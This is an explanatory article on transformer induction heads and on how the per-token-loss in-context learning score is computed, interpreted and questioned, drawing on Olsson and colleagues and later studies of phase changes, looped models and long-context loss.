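# How much of in-context learning induction heads account for, measured through per-token loss

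## What an induction head does and what it is said to explain

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. When a word or phrase recurs in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict what followed it before. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads in very small models. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the same heads might be most of the reason language models predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts. Both papers came from the AI company Anthropic and belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, partly to anticipate unsafe behaviour.

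### Next-token prediction and per-token loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better.

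Suppose a text reads "Mira Okafor unlocked the gate. At noon Mira" and the next word is "Okafor" again. (For simplicity, each word and the full stop count as one token here.) A model that gave "Okafor" a probability of 0.02 would have a loss of 3.91 nats on that token, and a model that gave it 0.60 would have a loss of 0.51. The difference of 3.4 nats is large, given that a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Such an improvement is hard to see in the average loss, which would fall by only 0.034 nats if one token in a hundred improved by 3.4 nats and the rest stayed the same.

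### Two meanings of in-context learning

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) averaged the loss at each position in 1,024-token texts. The loss fell as a power law in the position, so each doubling of the position cut it by roughly the same factor. Larger models also improved faster over the first tokens. The researchers were unsure whether the power law came from correlations in language or from the models' architecture and training.

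Later work suggests that the fall in loss comes at least partly from the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar curve, a power law plus a constant, for language and for the successive frames of video. For images, the loss is instead largest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the fact that uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, cannot grow as n grows, and hypothesizes that it shrinks as a power law. Any model that can use the earlier text can therefore reduce its loss somewhat. The mechanism by which a transformer uses that text still needs explaining.

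Olsson and colleagues call this falling loss in-context learning. Most people use the term in a different sense, which comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the paper's few-shot setting, the prompt contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's weights do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues measure few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gets the new case right. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

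The two quantities can change independently. By the 500th token of an ordinary article, a model has had the chance to pick up the language, the subject and the names of the people involved, which lowers its loss even if the article contains no worked examples. Olsson and colleagues chose the falling-loss meaning because it is more general and does not depend on a selection of tasks, accepting that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. They expected it to correlate on average with task performance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both quantities on 12 models and concluded that they capture different phenomena and depend on different attention heads. The claim about induction heads concerns falling loss, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

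### Attention heads and MLP layers

A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. At first, each vector represents only the token at its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer adds its output to them. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the current position to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

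Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put it, MLP layers process information within a position, while attention layers move it between positions. The moving is the work of attention heads, several of which operate side by side in each layer. A head computes three things from the vectors:

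- a query at the current position, which determines what will count as a match;
- a key at the current position and at each earlier one, for the query to match against;
- a value at each of those positions, which holds the information that the head can move.

A head gives a larger share of its attention to positions whose keys better match the query. The weight that position i places on position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), and the weights add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An induction head relies on the fact that queries and keys determine where it attends, while values and the linear map determine what it copies from there.

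### The circuit, step by step

An induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the example text, "Mira" is at position 1, "Okafor" is at position 2, and the second "Mira" is at position 9.

1. At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and adds to the vector of "Okafor" a record that this token follows "Mira". It does the same all along the text, so that "unlocked" carries a record that it follows "Okafor".
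2. At position 9, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mira".
3. The induction head computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head added. The query for "Mira" therefore matches position 2, whose record is "follows Mira". It does not match position 1, where "Mira" itself stands.
4. The induction head attends to position 2, and the value there carries the identity of the token, "Okafor". The head's output raises the logit of "Okafor" as the next token.

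Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. When there is no earlier match, the induction heads in their models attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

The circuit works the same way for any name, so it needs no stored fact about Mira Okafor. It works even on random tokens, provided the sequence repeats, and researchers use that property to identify induction heads. For the same reason, the circuit also raises the probability of the wrong token whenever the text does not repeat itself. If the sentence had gone on "At noon Mira locked it", the boost to "Okafor" might have pushed the probability of "locked" from 0.20 down to 0.08, and the loss on that token would have risen from 1.61 to 2.53 nats. How much an induction head lowers the average loss therefore depends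 on how often real text repeats its own pairs of tokens.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how closely real heads follow this description, and Olsson and colleagues published the result alongside their paper. Scherlis took two-layer models without MLP layers, replaced the attention of single heads with an idealised version, and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this avoided. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, avoided about 65%, and letting it also match on the last two tokens avoided another 10%. Even in models this small, these simple rules left about a quarter of the induction head's effect on the loss unexplained.

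The circuit can also take more than one form. In OpenAI's older GPT-2 model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version that uses token positions. An earlier head attends from the second "Mira" to the first and copies the first one's position to the second. The induction head then attends to the position right after the first "Mira". This version also needs two heads in sequence.

### Why one layer is not enough

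In the first layer of a transformer, the vector at each position contains only the token there and its place in the text. A first-layer head at the second "Mira" can compare "Mira" with "Okafor", but the vector for "Okafor" doesn't yet contain which token came before it. An earlier head has to add that information, so the induction head has to be in a later layer.

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely than induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model without MLP layers and found that about 10 of its 12 heads were mostly copying heads. Such a head makes an earlier token more likely to recur where the training data suggest it could plausibly fit. This is useful for common phrases but helps little with two names that never appeared together in training, because the training data contain no statistics on whether one follows the other.

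Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position, which provides the missing information without a second layer. One-layer models with this change gained the large improvement at later positions that ordinary one-layer models lack. This is good evidence that the keys limit ordinary one-layer models, rather than some other weakness of shallow models, though the experiment covered only models of one and two layers.

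*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a mathematical proof. The task is to output, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. A one-layer transformer can solve this on texts of n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the length of the vectors and p the number of bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve it with constant h and m, and with p growing only as the logarithm of n.

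The proof turns a one-layer model into a way of sending messages. Alice holds k secret bits, Bob holds a number i, and Alice may send Bob a single message, from which he must work out the i-th bit. Alice does not know i, so the message needs at least k bits. To turn this into an induction task, Alice's bits are placed in a row, and Bob puts a question mark before the i-th bit and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. Solving the induction task at that last position means giving the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the i-th bit.

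In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the whole sequence, which splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. For each head, Alice only has to send the average and total weight for her part, and Bob can finish the calculation. The message's length is proportional to h × m × p. It must be at least k bits long, and k is about half of n, so the model has to grow with the length of the text. The argument fails for a two-layer model, because by the second layer the vectors at Alice's positions can already contain information about Bob's neighbouring symbols.

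The theorem applies to models that get the task right on every possible input, so a one-layer model can still predict some of the repetition in ordinary text, as the copying heads do. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even for a harder version of the task, in which the match must cover the last several tokens instead of just one.

### The weak and the strong form of the claim

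Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and distinguished two claims about induction heads. The weak claim is that induction heads produce some of the fall in loss at later token positions, and the strong claim is that they produce most of it, in both large and small models.

The weak form is hard to doubt. A head that copies what followed an earlier match has more matches to draw on as the text gets longer, so it should help more at token 500 than at token 50. The authors acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't show how large the contribution is. To support the strong form, the contribution has to be measured and found to account for more than half of in-context learning.

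The strong form also relies on the idea that, in large models, the same kind of circuit matches tokens that are merely similar and completes the pattern with something similar to what came before. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 40-layer model that behaves as an induction head on repeated random tokens. When given a sentence in English, then French, then German, the same head attends to the word in the earlier versions that should be translated next. Examples like this make the strong form more plausible, since literal repetition alone might not explain enough of in-context learning, but they also make it harder to test. Removing such a head removes both the literal copying and the looser matching, so the resulting damage can't be used to measure either one separately.

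In their abstract, Olsson and colleagues claim only "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They rate the case for a majority as strong in small models without MLP layers, but only medium, and correlational, in large ones. Later papers have often dropped this caution. *What One Cannot, Two Can* presents it as well known that in-context learning emerges in transformers because of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt describe a prevailing view that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning, and they cite Olsson and colleagues among its sources, although the score in that paper measures loss by position, not accuracy on tasks.

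## Computing the in-context learning score from loss at each position

The strong form of the claim is that induction heads account for more than half of in-context learning, so testing it requires a measure of total in-context learning. The in-context learning score is that measure, and anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can compute it.

### From 10,000 texts to one number

Olsson and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long, from their dataset and used the same texts for every model at every stage of training. The calculation has three steps.

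1. Run the model on each text and record the loss on every token.
2. At each position, average the loss over the 10,000 texts. The result is a curve of 512 values, L(1) to L(512).
3. Take the difference between two points on the curve: score = L(50) − L(500).

If the average loss is 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, the score is 0.4. Later papers sometimes call this the token-loss difference.

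Olsson and colleagues call their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrary. A text's language and document type are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is close to the end of a 512-token text.

The sign of the score varies within their paper. The formal definition and the graphs use the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, so a model that improves has a score of about −0.4. Elsewhere the paper reverses the subtraction and reports 0.4 for the same models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, use the positive direction, in which a higher score means more improvement. One of their models briefly had a score of −0.72, just after they had copied some of its layers and before they trained it further, which means it predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones.

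Kapl and colleagues also replace L(50) with the mean loss over positions 40 to 60, and L(500) with the mean over positions 490 to 510, so that an unusual value at a single position matters less. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose the losses at one position have a standard deviation of 3 nats. An average over 10,000 texts then has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, a tenth of the score. Averaging over 21 positions at each end would cut that to about 0.01 nats if the losses were independent, but losses on neighbouring tokens are partly related, so the real gain is smaller. Using the same texts for every model also helps when comparing models, because an unusually hard set of tokens at position 500 then raises the loss of all of them.

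The choice of texts can also affect the score. If some texts ended before position 500, the early average would cover all the texts and the late average only the longer ones, which might be easier or harder to predict for other reasons. Olsson and colleagues avoid this by using texts of equal length. Kapl and colleagues keep only documents long enough to fill the model's whole context, the stretch of text it can process at once.

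Neither procedure compares the same token with and without its context. The score compares different tokens, at positions 50 and 500, on the assumption that they are equally hard to predict apart from the amount of text before them. That assumption is reasonable for an average over thousands of varied texts, but it would be less safe if, say, every document opened with the same legal notice.

### What 0.4 nats amounts to

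A difference of 0.4 nats is about 0.58 bits. Because the loss is an average of log probabilities, a drop of that size multiplies the geometric mean of the right token's probability by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If that mean were 0.10 at position 50, it would be about 0.15 at position 500.

Individual tokens can differ greatly from this average. The score would be 0.4 if every token became 1.5 times as likely, or if nine tokens in ten stayed the same and the tenth improved by 4 nats, which makes it about 55 times as likely. Literal copying should produce something closer to the second pattern, because it helps only where a text repeats itself, whereas a better sense of the subject might help a little on many tokens. The size of the score alone is therefore not evidence for either mechanism.

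### The slope against the logarithm of position

A score based on two points also gives no information about the curve between them. One model might make its entire improvement by position 150 and then stop, while another improves steadily up to position 500. Olsson and colleagues therefore also measure the slope of the loss against the natural logarithm of the position:

slope at position i = dL / d ln(i)

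The logarithm gives equal weight to equal proportional increases in context, so going from 50 tokens to 100 counts as much as going from 250 to 500. This suits a loss curve that falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A slope of −0.17 would mean that 1% more context lowers the loss by about 0.0017 nats.

The in-context learning score is the slope of loss against log position, added up between positions 50 and 500, with the sign reversed. Since 500 is ten times 50, the distance between them on the logarithmic scale is ln(10), or about 2.3. A score of 0.4 therefore corresponds to an average slope of −0.17, which means loss falls by 0.12 nats each time the context doubles.

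Olsson and colleagues plot the slope of the loss at every position and every stage of training. The plot is evidence that the jump in the score early in training is not an accident of choosing positions 50 and 500. Before the jump, the loss largely stops falling at around position 50, but afterwards it keeps falling at later positions.

The slope can also be used to estimate the improvement after position 500, which the score leaves out. If the loss kept falling as a power law, a model that went from 3.0 nats at position 50 to 2.6 at position 500 would reach about 2.25 at position 5,000. The score would not include this further drop of 0.35 nats, which is nearly as large as the 0.4-nat drop it measures.

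### Nearly the same score in small and large models

Once induction heads have formed, the score is about 0.4 nats in nearly all of the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, from those with two layers to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. One-layer models are the exception, with a much lower score. The similarity across sizes is strange, as Olsson and colleagues also found, because larger models do better on almost every other measure and one would expect them to make better use of context too.

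They first checked whether the choice of positions was responsible by comparing the loss at token 8,192, the last that the large models can process at once, with the loss at various earlier positions. For every earlier position they tried, the improvement varied only slightly with model size. For some positions, small models improved slightly more than large ones.

The loss curves may partly explain why the in-context learning score varies little with model size. Large models have a lower loss than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in large and small models. Subtracting the loss at position 500 from the loss at position 50 removes the gap that already exists at position 50, and with it most of the benefit of size. Small models improve slightly faster around position 100, which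 "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" interprets as small models picking up easy information that large models had already obtained from the first few tokens.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models do so well at the start of a text because they may have learned more about the world and so need less information from the text. For example, a model might identify a famous person from a first name and an occupation, before the surname appears. They did not test this example.

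It is still unclear why large and small models should improve equally after position 50. Large models start from a lower loss there and have presumably already made the easiest gains, so another 0.4 nats should be harder to find. They are presumably also better at finding it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls it a mystery that these two effects should cancel out so exactly. It also raises the possibility that what a model can learn from the context overlaps little with what it can learn in other ways, in which case the later gains do not get harder as models improve. Names introduced in a text would fit this idea. Stored knowledge cannot reveal the surname of a newly invented character, so a large and a small model could both gain about the same from seeing it once and copying it later.

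The constant score is weak evidence for induction heads, even though that example makes them look like a natural explanation. Different mechanisms could produce the same score at different model sizes, as Olsson and colleagues warn. The early gains also count against a broader version of the claim. Hardly any pair of tokens recurs within the first ten tokens of a text, so literal induction is an unlikely source of the large models' early advantage. A complete explanation of the score could therefore still miss much of what large models do with a short piece of text.

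### When a higher score comes with a higher loss

The score compares a model's loss on later tokens with its own loss on earlier tokens, so it can rise because the model predicts later tokens better or because it predicts earlier tokens worse. Kapl and colleagues found a clear case of this when they compared three models based on the same 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design.

The standard model has 36 separate layers. The looped model has only 28 layers and about 2.45 billion parameters, but it runs eight of its layers twice, so it also performs 36 layers of computation. The third, "grown" model started training with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied four layers from its middle until it had 36, letting the copies develop separately. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

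The looped and grown models predicted early tokens worse than the standard model, especially the first eight, but both improved more from position 50 onwards. The looped model never caught up, even by the end of the 4,096-token context. The grown model was still behind at position 500, the last position used in the score, but it caught up at around position 1,000 and had lower loss after that. Its average loss over all positions was also lower.

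A little algebra shows how this happens. Let g(i) be the looped model's loss at position i minus the standard model's loss at the same position. Then:

looped model's score − standard model's score = g(50) − g(500)

If the looped model were 0.10 nats worse at position 50 and 0.06 nats worse at position 500, its score would be 0.04 higher, although it was worse at both. Kapl and colleagues therefore also report the early and late averages separately. Reporting both is also useful when researchers remove attention heads and recompute the score, since the removal may raise the loss at early or late positions.

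The looped model's pattern also fits the suggestion that stored knowledge matters most at the start of a text. It has fewer parameters to store facts in, and it does worst where there is little context to compensate. But parameter count cannot be the full explanation, because the grown model ends up with as many layers as the standard one and is also behind it at the start of a text.

A model with a higher score can still be good at solving problems. The looped and grown models both solved more problems than the standard model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with anywhere from zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. On nine multiple-choice tests, the looped model averaged 60.5%, the standard model 61.3% and the grown model 62.9%. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences like these could be due to chance.

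The score can also fall while a model gets better. It declined during training in all three models because loss fell more at early positions than at late ones. Olsson and colleagues had found that the score stayed constant after its early jump, but that result does not hold for every model and dataset. A model with a declining score isn't necessarily losing the ability to use context, and a model's use of context may still be changing when its score is constant.

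### Loss by position in long contexts

500 tokens is only about a page of text, and current models often process tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Several recent papers measure the loss at much later positions.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (*Large language models and the entropy of English*, 2025) measured loss at each position in four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers converted the results to characters. They also cut a random number of characters, up to 100, from the start of each text, so that a given position would not always fall at the same point in a document. On ordinary web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to reach a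 plateau. A model with an in-context learning score of 0.4 on one collection of texts could therefore have a different score on another.

Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, but the models differed considerably below 100 characters (about 20 tokens). Much of the difference between models is therefore at the very start of a text, as Olsson and colleagues also found. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in their training data and in how much further training they had received.

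Scheibner and colleagues also found that roughly half of the decline in the models' average uncertainty comes from a growing group of tokens that the models can predict with near certainty. The other half comes from a gradual shift among the remaining tokens. The near-certain predictions could plausibly come from copying, and the gradual shift from a better grasp of subject and style, but the measurement does not identify either cause.

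Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that its loss after short contexts came close to its final value early in training, while its loss after long contexts improved much more slowly. Kapl and colleagues saw the early positions improve more, but the apparent conflict may come from how each group measured improvement. Scheibner and colleagues compared proportional changes over a range from a few characters to about 2,000 tokens, whereas Kapl and colleagues compared absolute changes at positions around 50 and 500. Position 50 is already past the very short contexts that models learn to handle first.

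The longest measurement comes from NVIDIA's (2025) white paper on the Nemotron 3 models. It plots the cumulative average loss, meaning the mean loss over all tokens up to each position, on collections of computer code more than a million tokens long. For the smallest model in the family, a hybrid with only a few attention layers among layers of another type, this average kept falling up to a million tokens. But a cumulative average can keep falling long after the loss itself has stopped. If the loss were 1.0 nats for the first 100,000 tokens and exactly 0.8 for all the rest, the cumulative average would be 0.90 at 200,000 tokens and 0.82 at a million. *MesaNet* (2025), a paper about an alternative to the transformer, recommends plotting the loss at each position separately because cumulative averages hide where the loss stops falling. NVIDIA's result shows that later tokens were on average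 easier to predict than earlier ones, but not that the millionth token benefited from all of the code before it.

Another approach is to predict the same token twice, once with the full text and once with only the most recent part. This avoids comparing different tokens at different positions. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) does this with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model on 10,000 government reports, nearly all of them 32,768 tokens long. It counts the tokens whose loss is below 2 nats with the full context and more than 2 nats higher with only the most recent 4,096 tokens. These make up 1.42% of all tokens. Each becomes at least seven times as likely with the full context. Together, they lower the average loss by only about 0.03 nats if each improves by just over 2 nats, and by more if some improve further. The number of such tokens per report ranges from 6 to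 more than 7,000.

A comparison in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) suggests that much of the improvement in long texts does not depend on exact recall. Its method limits attention to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens and compensates by continuing to train a quarter of the model's layers on the text as the model reads it. On books, a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer at every position up to 128,000 tokens. Most of its advantage was at the earlier positions and little remained near the end, so its loss fell less from early to late than the transformer's did. This is the reverse of the looped model's case, because here the model with the lower loss throughout improved less.

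The two models differed far more at finding a pass-key hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer succeeded 99% of the time and the other model 6%. This task requires looking up an exact string far back in the text, which is close to what an induction head does. Evidently, either that ability made little difference to the average loss on books, or the other model compensated in another way. A model's loss late in a long text is therefore a poor guide to how well it can copy from the beginning.

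## Comparing token losses before and after induction heads form

The in-context learning score is low at the start of training, then more than doubles within a short period, the same period in which induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, and it is their main evidence about large models.

### A short period early in training

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model throughout training and computed the score for each snapshot. The score starts below 0.15 nats, rises to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stays there. For the large models, this rise takes up perhaps 1–2% of training. The small models, which have one to six layers, change earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

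Prefix-matching scores jump in the same period. When the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, this score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

The training loss also has a visible bump during the phase change. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster, and Olsson and colleagues found no other point in training where this happens. A new skill that affects few tokens, such as arithmetic, would barely change the average loss, so the bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions.

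One-layer models form no induction heads, their loss curve has no bump, and their in-context learning score never rises much. The loss curves of the other small models first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change.

The in-context learning score and the bump in the loss curve both come from token losses, so it is not very surprising that they change together. Prefix-matching scores come from attention patterns on random tokens, so their agreement with the in-context learning score is more informative. Olsson and colleagues also chose the window's boundaries by how fast the in-context learning score was changing. That choice guarantees that the score rises inside the window, but not that induction heads form there.

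### The Dursleys and Mrs Potter

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens at the start and end of the phase change, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes were on tokens that repeat something from earlier in the passage.

The models split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The phrase occurs several times. After the phase change, the loss on "leys" in a later occurrence is much lower, because the model can copy the end of the name from an earlier one.

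The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" goes up. "Mrs" has occurred twice by then, both times before "Dursley", so the model now gives too much probability to "D", the first token of "Dursley".

An induction head should cause both effects, as in the example of Mira Okafor. The new error is stronger evidence for one. A model could get better at predicting "leys" for many reasons, including having seen the name elsewhere in its training data, but it is harder to see why general improvement would make "Potter" less likely after "Mrs".

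The passage is evidence that the models start copying, but it doesn't show how much copying contributes to the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues describe it as an anecdote that gives some intuition. They add that the changes are exactly what one would expect if induction heads contributed most of in-context learning, but one would expect the same changes if the heads contributed only a third.

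### Ten thousand token losses on one plot

Olsson and colleagues also made the comparison on a much larger scale. They picked one random token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every snapshot's loss on those tokens, which gave a list of 10,000 losses per snapshot. The 12 small models had 200 snapshots each, for a total of 2,400 lists.

Principal component analysis reduced each snapshot's list of token losses to two numbers. The first is the weighted sum of the losses that varies most across the snapshots. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each snapshot becomes a point on a plot, and a model's training becomes a path.

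An example with two tokens shows how to read such a path. One token completes a common phrase, and the other is the second "Okafor" in a text. Early in training, the loss on the common phrase might fall from 6 nats to 2 while the loss on "Okafor" stays near 10. Later, the loss on "Okafor" might fall to 1 while the other stays near 2. The average loss falls in both stages, but the path first runs mostly along the common phrase's axis and then turns to run mostly along the axis for "Okafor".

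The paths of the real models turn sharply during the phase change, except in one-layer models, which means that loss has started to improve on a different mix of tokens. The method uses no information about attention heads or repetition in the text, so it was not designed to find induction. It also cannot identify the cause, because any new ability that affected enough tokens could turn the path. Removing single heads gives firmer evidence of the cause, since removing induction heads tends to reverse the changes in these token losses.

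### What "over 75%" means

Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change. The calculation is simple:

fraction formed in the window = 1 − (score at the start ÷ score at the end)

If the score rises from 0.15 nats to 0.4, the increase is 62.5% of the final score. The increase reaches 75% only if the score starts at 0.1 nats or lower. The paper puts the starting score at "less than 0.15", so its rounded figures are compatible with the 75% claim but don't establish it.

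Olsson and colleagues call it naive to treat this fraction as the share of in-context learning that induction heads account for. Doing so assumes that induction heads cause the whole rise, that they take over none of the work that other mechanisms did before, and that nothing replaces them later.

The strong form of the claim, which requires induction heads to contribute more than 0.2 of the final 0.4 nats, is quite sensitive to the first assumption. If the score starts at 0.1 nats, it rises by 0.3, and the claim fails if other mechanisms contribute 0.1 of that rise. If the score starts at 0.15 nats, it rises by only 0.25, and the claim fails if other mechanisms contribute 0.05.

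The fraction of the score that formed in the window could also underestimate induction heads' share of the final score. Some of the early score may come from simpler kinds of copying, like the copying one-layer models do. Induction heads could later replace this copying on the same tokens and predict them better.

### Other explanations for the timing

The most serious alternative explanation is that other useful mechanisms form at the same time as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change could be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms to form. They consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads and therefore more room for such mechanisms. If so, induction heads would still appear when in-context learning improves, but they might produce less than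 half of the improvement.

Timing is also hard to measure in the large models. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, so around 40 snapshots fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The large models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, mostly at step counts that double each time. One is at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next is at 4.3 billion or later. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous.

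Models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could have triggered the phase change in all of them, however many there were. Two results count against this. Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models on books alone, and these also went through the phase change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the training examples that most influenced induction heads are spread evenly over training, not concentrated around the jump in induction scores. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in a window during the jump.

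The training schedule is another possible cause. In the small models, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, rises gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This warm-up ends within the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues mention the overlap but do not think a scheduled change caused the phase change. One-layer models with the same schedule do not go through the phase change, so the warm-up alone cannot cause it, though it could still affect the timing.

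### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture, to see whether the rise in the score would move when induction heads became easier to form. They used the blended keys mentioned earlier, which they call "smeared keys":

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the head's usual key at position j, and kⱼ₋₁ is its key at the position before. Each head learns its own number α during training, and the function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 1, the head works as usual, and if it is 0, the key at "Okafor" is the one "Mira" would normally have. A head at the second "Mira" can then find "Okafor" without relying on an earlier layer, and it still copies "Okafor" because the values stay the same.

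If induction heads are the main cause of the rise in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared them with ordinary models. The score rose sharply in the one-layer model and earlier than usual in the two-layer model.

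These results rule out some of the other explanations, at least for small models. A one-layer model has no second layer, so its rise cannot come from learning to combine layers. The smeared-key models trained on the same schedule as the ordinary ones, so the schedule alone does not determine when the rise happens.

However, smeared keys give a head information about the previous token that it may use for more than induction, such as detecting particular pairs of words learned in training. A model might also get most of its score from induction heads when they are easy to form, but still rely on other mechanisms in an ordinary architecture. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score. They consider the experiment weak evidence about large models, where induction heads might not account for all in-context learning.

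Later researchers have used the same idea to improve models. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes heads that can mix the values of neighbouring tokens as well as their keys, which makes induction easier to learn. The change adds only four learnable parameters per head. But an overall improvement from such a change would not show how much of an ordinary model's score comes from induction heads.

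### Predicting when induction heads form

The point at which induction heads form depends on how a model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied 35 models with between 50 million and about 7 billion parameters. They tracked the highest prefix-matching score in each model and marked the point where it starts to climb. Two settings predict that point well. The batch size, B, is the number of sequences that the model processes before each update to its weights, and the context size, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence:

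updates before induction heads form ≈ 573,800 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C gives the number of training tokens:

tokens before induction heads form ≈ 573,800 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. The number of parameters made no detectable difference. The table shows the formula's results for four combinations of settings.

| Training setup | Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
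|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| Large batches | 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| Pythia, a series of public models | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | about 128 | 8,192 | 360 | 370 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts mean fewer updates but more tokens before the heads form, so the figure of 2.5 billion tokens depends on batch size and context length. Olsson and colleagues used the same context size for their small and large models, and about the same number of tokens per update early in training. According to the formula, induction heads should then form at about the same point in all of them. That makes the agreement across model sizes weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. The later window for the large models may also be partly a result of having so few snapshots.

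The prediction of 370 million tokens is still well below the observed 1 to 3 billion. A context of 8,192 tokens is four times the longest that Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula. They suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads because the model has to find the right token among many more. The long learning-rate warm-up may also have delayed them. In the models Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves, the warm-up took only 1% of training, or about 10 million tokens. With large batches, induction heads formed long after the warm-up ended, so its end is not a necessary trigger.

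Other work, including *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), also finds that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads. This appears to conflict with the formula, in which a longer context means fewer updates before induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a study of artificial recall tasks. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, which can outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer context. Artificial tasks may isolate that difficulty.

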